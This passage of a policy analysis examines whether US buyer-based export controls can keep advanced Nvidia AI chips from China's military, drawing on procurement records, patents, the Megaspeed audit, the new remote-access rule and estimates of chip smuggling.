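In its fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the research nonprofit C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS considers these figures an undercount because they include only chips that the procurement documents mentioned explicitly. However, one of the fact sheet's four examples was a tender that had not yet led to an award. Not all of the buyers were military. Another example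 was a medical AI platform at Peking University, whose ties to the defense industry C4ADS describes as indirect.

Nvidia lists more than 120 Chinese firms as partners, and at least 23 of them have won bids from organizations with military ties since 2022, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, published in July 2026. The customers included five of the Seven Sons universities, subsidiaries of three large defense contractors and one PLA unit. One partner, the Suzhou subsidiary of the server maker Amax, won more than 7 million yuan of contracts from four of the universities. The largest contract was for servers with chips matching Nvidia's specifications.

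Matching a specification is weaker evidence than naming a chip, because another company's product may also qualify. The records do not show that every deal involved Nvidia products, or that the winning bidders delivered. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military contracts had included Nvidia products. Nvidia said that companies in its partner network do not necessarily receive products from it. Some of its less powerful chips can also be sold legally to blacklisted universities if the chips are made outside the US and meet other conditions. The bids are a good reason to examine how Nvidia vets its partners, but they do not show that any partner broke the law.

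### Delivery and use

An award is more likely than a tender to end in delivery. Baptista notes that Chinese law requires public procurement agencies to check that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner. A supplier that passes this check can still fail to deliver.

Patent applications provide separate evidence that military researchers use Nvidia chips. Reuters found 35 applications from the previous two years in which academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons referred to using A100s. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had used A100s to train the model.

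Patents and purchase notices don't normally show when a chip left the US or who exported it. Reuters could not determine whether the military's chips had been stockpiled before the restrictions. An A100 mentioned in a 2025 patent might have been smuggled into China, exported there legally in 2021, or rented from a company that owned it.

### Does the PLA need Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on US chips because of security concerns, and that China does not need them to build up its military. After the WireScreen study, a company spokesperson told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had more than enough domestic chips. Another spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that restricted chips would be a nonstarter for military applications without support, software or maintenance.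 Nvidia has lobbied for looser limits on its sales to China, so it has a strong interest in making this argument.

The purchasing records make it hard to believe that the PLA has no interest in Nvidia's chips. "A few dozen" also looks too low as an estimate of demand, since CSET found contracts for 97 mostly US-designed AI chips in 2020 alone. It could conceivably be right for the number of restricted Nvidia chips the Chinese military has today, but Rizzo acknowledged that Nvidia cannot track individual resales of its products.

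It is harder to judge whether the PLA needs the chips. Some evidence suggests that it is shifting to domestic hardware. Many of the documents in McFaul and Bresnick's dataset require Chinese technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips, which did not appear in the 2020 contracts that CSET studied. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, found that the PLA was making more use of contractors that claimed to rely entirely on domestic hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this.

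Military-linked academics filed 35 patent applications citing A100s but only 15 citing Huawei's Ascend chips over the same period. A senior colonel at the National University of Defense Technology told Reuters in 2024 that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". In November 2026 a US congressional commission concluded that the PLA was still seeking advanced Nvidia chips while Chinese processors lagged behind, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

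Small numbers of chips could still be useful. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg Economics analyst, told Bloomberg that one server with eight GPUs was enough to adapt a leading open Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that H200s would do this significantly faster than domestic chips. This suggests that Nvidia's chips would speed up the PLA's work, but not that the PLA needs them to do it.

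CSET's researchers think that greater access to US chips would "likely" strengthen China's military AI. The demand they found supports that view, but they did not measure the effect. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they cannot tell from the documents how much the PLA uses US chips, and Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the requests had produced working systems that the PLA adopted.

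## Whether controls on buyers can keep AI chips from the Chinese military

The attraction of a buyer-based control is that it leaves civilian trade alone. A Chinese games company gets its chips, the PLA doesn't, and US chip designers keep most of their sales. For this to work, four premises have to hold:

- Sellers can identify military buyers.
- Chips stay with the approved buyer.
- Using a chip requires possessing it.
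- Civilian AI progress does not pass to the military.

### Identifying military buyers

Sellers can easily identify and refuse an order from a PLA unit or a blacklisted university, and the failed tenders that WireScreen found suggest that refusals have some effect. But the PLA mostly buys through intermediaries, such as the unlisted firms in the 2020 contracts that CSET studied, so a seller who checks only the names on an order may find nothing wrong.

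The immediate buyer's business can also reveal very little about the eventual user. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Chinese financing filings about Moonshot AI, a civilian developer. According to the filings, a company that distributes drones owns the restricted Nvidia servers that Moonshot rents in China, and it had acquired them from an online liquor seller's subsidiary. Moonshot disputes this account.

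BIS has tried to restrict more buyers based on who owns them. Its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically apply Entity List restrictions to any company that listed entities own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. BIS (2025) explained that the rule adds the stakes together, so two listed companies with 25 percent each would be enough. BIS's announcement described the rule as closing loopholes and discussed the Military End-User List alongside the Entity List. The rule could help with foreign subsidiaries of listed arms makers, which section 744.21 does not cover unless the list names them.

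The rule has been suspended since November 2025, and BIS has extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. If the rule were in force, exporters would have to trace ownership through several layers of companies, and it would still miss independent resellers. It would probably also miss many of the privately owned suppliers in CSET's 2025 study, because most of the arms makers on the US lists are state-owned.

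In July 2024 BIS proposed widening the military controls. Selling any item subject to the EAR to a military end user would require a license, so it would no longer matter whether a GPU was classified as 3A991 or EAR99. A new category of "military-support" end users would cover organizations that help the military without belonging to it, and selling them anything on the Commerce Control List would require a license.

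The chip industry objected to the proposal's breadth. A company selling ordinary chips would have to investigate whether each customer supported the military in some way, while a foreign competitor outside US jurisdiction could make the sale without doing so. The proposal would also do little about a reseller that conceals its customer, since a longer list of prohibited users doesn't help a seller who has the wrong name. BIS does not appear to have adopted the proposal, and the H200 rule of January 2026 still used the existing definitions.

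### Keeping chips with the approved buyer

Even a seller that has identified its customer correctly has little control over the chips after delivery. This matters most in Southeast Asia, where companies could until recently buy advanced chips with fewer restrictions than buyers in China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to study how restricted Nvidia chips likely reach China, and identified shipment through Southeast Asia as one of the main pathways.

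One dispute concerned Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. If a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent bought restricted chips for a data center in Malaysia, it was unclear whether the seller needed a license because of the parent's nationality. Part of the confusion probably came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this left doubt about the parts of the rule that had codified earlier BIS guidance.

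BIS issued guidance addressing the gap on May 31, 2026. By November it was saying that a license was already required for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company was located. This clarifies the legal position for a seller who knows about the parent, but it doesn't help if the company conceals its ownership or moves the chips after they arrive.

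The largest public test of whether chips stay with their buyer is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025, it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but Grunewald reports that two of them denied having any of Megaspeed's servers.

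The missing 50,000 chips do not prove smuggling. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, though it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling any.

The US government's public statements have also been cautious. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement on November 17 that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

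On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). BIS did not state that diversion had occurred, and Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights.

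Nothing in the public record shows that Megaspeed's chips reached the PLA, but the case suggests that naming buyers is a weak way to control chips. More than a year passed between the start of the investigation and Nvidia's audit, and neither the audit nor the inspection has produced a public account of where every chip is. The Entity List designation restricts future sales but does not recover chips the company already has.

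BIS's latest remedy targets the countries where it considers diversion most likely. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The license requirement lets officials ask why a little-known company wants thousands of chips before it receives them. It also burdens legitimate buyers in all five countries. Diversion could move to other countries, though BIS has left room to add more to the list.

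### Using chips without possessing them

Megaspeed could rent chips to Chinese companies without moving the chips into China, because the companies could use servers in Malaysia over a network. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The military end-user rule covers exporting, reexporting and transferring goods, so it is poorly suited to controlling this kind of remote use.

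BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, created section 744.24. The section requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

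The rule also applies when a data center starts serving such customers after it has received the chips. The operator may need a license even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The license requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies.

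BIS justified the rule on military grounds, warning that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train or run models that help with weapons development and cyber operations. But the test is where the customer is headquartered, so a provider does not have to decide whether the customer is military. This avoids the difficult definitions in section 744.21, though the exporter's duty still depends on "knowledge" of who the data center's customers are.

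The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance. Morrison Foerster says it applies to a single data center or to several linked ones. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 would account for about 2 percent of it. The rule could therefore restrict the large clusters that Chinese developers need to train leading models while leaving a small military rental below the threshold, if the data center has few other Chinese customers.

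A lower threshold would cover more of these rentals but require cloud companies to investigate many more small customers. And the PLA units described in the procurement records were often looking for computing power inside China. Section 744.24 applies to data centers everywhere, but US officials have little ability to inspect a Chinese data center or see who is using it.

Companies are likely to contest parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "significant but contestable". The public can comment until January 19, 2027. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency's press release, states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

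### Keeping civilian progress out of military hands

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, including the PLA. Downloading them involves no sale, so an exporter can't check the buyer against a list or refuse the order. The developer may never learn that the military has downloaded the model. A listed organization that can't download the model directly can get a copy from someone else.

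Limited US jurisdiction is also a problem. The EAR generally don't cover publicly available software and technology, and a model that a Chinese company trains in China is not a US export. The AI Diffusion Rule created a classification for certain model weights, but BIS never enforced it and formally removed it in November 2026. Even if enforced, it would have been poorly suited to Chinese models that were already public.

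To make a difference, a control has to act earlier, when the developer is acquiring the computing power to train the model. McFaul and Bresnick recommend this in their 2026 CSET analysis.

The drawback is that the US gives up the main advantage of a buyer-based control. It has to restrict civilian companies that may have no military customers, and US chip designers lose their business. The benefit is also uncertain. Limiting computing power can delay better models, but the Chinese military can still use the ones that Chinese companies have already published.

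### Enforcement and the scale of diversion

The government has brought more chip-smuggling cases recently. According to the November joint statement, prosecutors had charged seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people connected to the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth about $2.5 billion through a company in Southeast Asia.

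No public penalty for selling AI chips appears to be based on a violation of section 744.21. This is not surprising, because the chip-based rules are easier to enforce. Prosecutors have to show that someone knowingly sent restricted chips to China without a license, but not that the final user was military. The Entity List is also a simpler basis for a case. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a US company, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to the National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List.

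Checking users in China is harder because BIS agents need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce to inspect a company. Since 2022 BIS has had a policy of restricting companies whose government keeps preventing an inspection, which gives Beijing some reason to cooperate. But an inspection can only show where the chips are that day, and it reveals little about who uses them remotely.

Estimates suggest that enforcement has caught only part of the smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

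*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, covers a longer period and measures computing power instead of counting chips. Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining the distributions from two estimates. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated the size of China's gray market from the number of sellers and how much each one sold, giving a median of about 700,000.

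The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses about hidden activity. Epoch AI's central assumption was that authorities and journalists had detected only about a quarter of the diversion. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged total, and the allegations in both cases remain unproved. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

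In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as differences in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

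None of these figures includes remote use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That is a useful measure of how much the controls on physical exports miss, but not of illegal activity, because much of the remote use was legal. The estimates also don't show how many of the chips the PLA uses.

### What the US should do instead

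CSET's 2022 study of PLA purchases favored controls based on chip features, adopted jointly with US allies, and warned against an embargo. Allied cooperation mattered because the chips in the study were made in Taiwan and South Korea. A control based on features also works when the seller doesn't know who the final customer is. Under an embargo on ordinary chips, US companies would have lost much more civilian business, and Chinese customers would have had a stronger reason to switch to domestic suppliers.

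The US adopted much of this approach in October 2022, but acted before seeking allied support. The earlier study focused mainly on chips the PLA bought. In CSET's 2026 analysis, McFaul and Bresnick also want to slow the civilian companies whose models the PLA uses. Their argument is strongest for large training clusters, which are difficult to assemble from small smuggled shipments.

The Trump administration holds that the US can sell some advanced chips to China if it attaches the right conditions. BIS says it wants to promote "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. Sales bring US companies revenue and may keep Chinese developers using American hardware. BIS relies on the volume cap and the seller's certification to limit the military risk of H200 sales.

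The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) doubts that the certification can work, because US officials can't verify who uses an H200 once it is in China. This objection is hard to answer because the PLA's known orders are small. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US began allowing sales in December 2025. If one in 400 reached the PLA, it would have 100 of them, more than all the AI chips CSET found in the 2020 contracts. The limit on volume is more credible, since BIS can count the chips it licenses without knowing who will use them.
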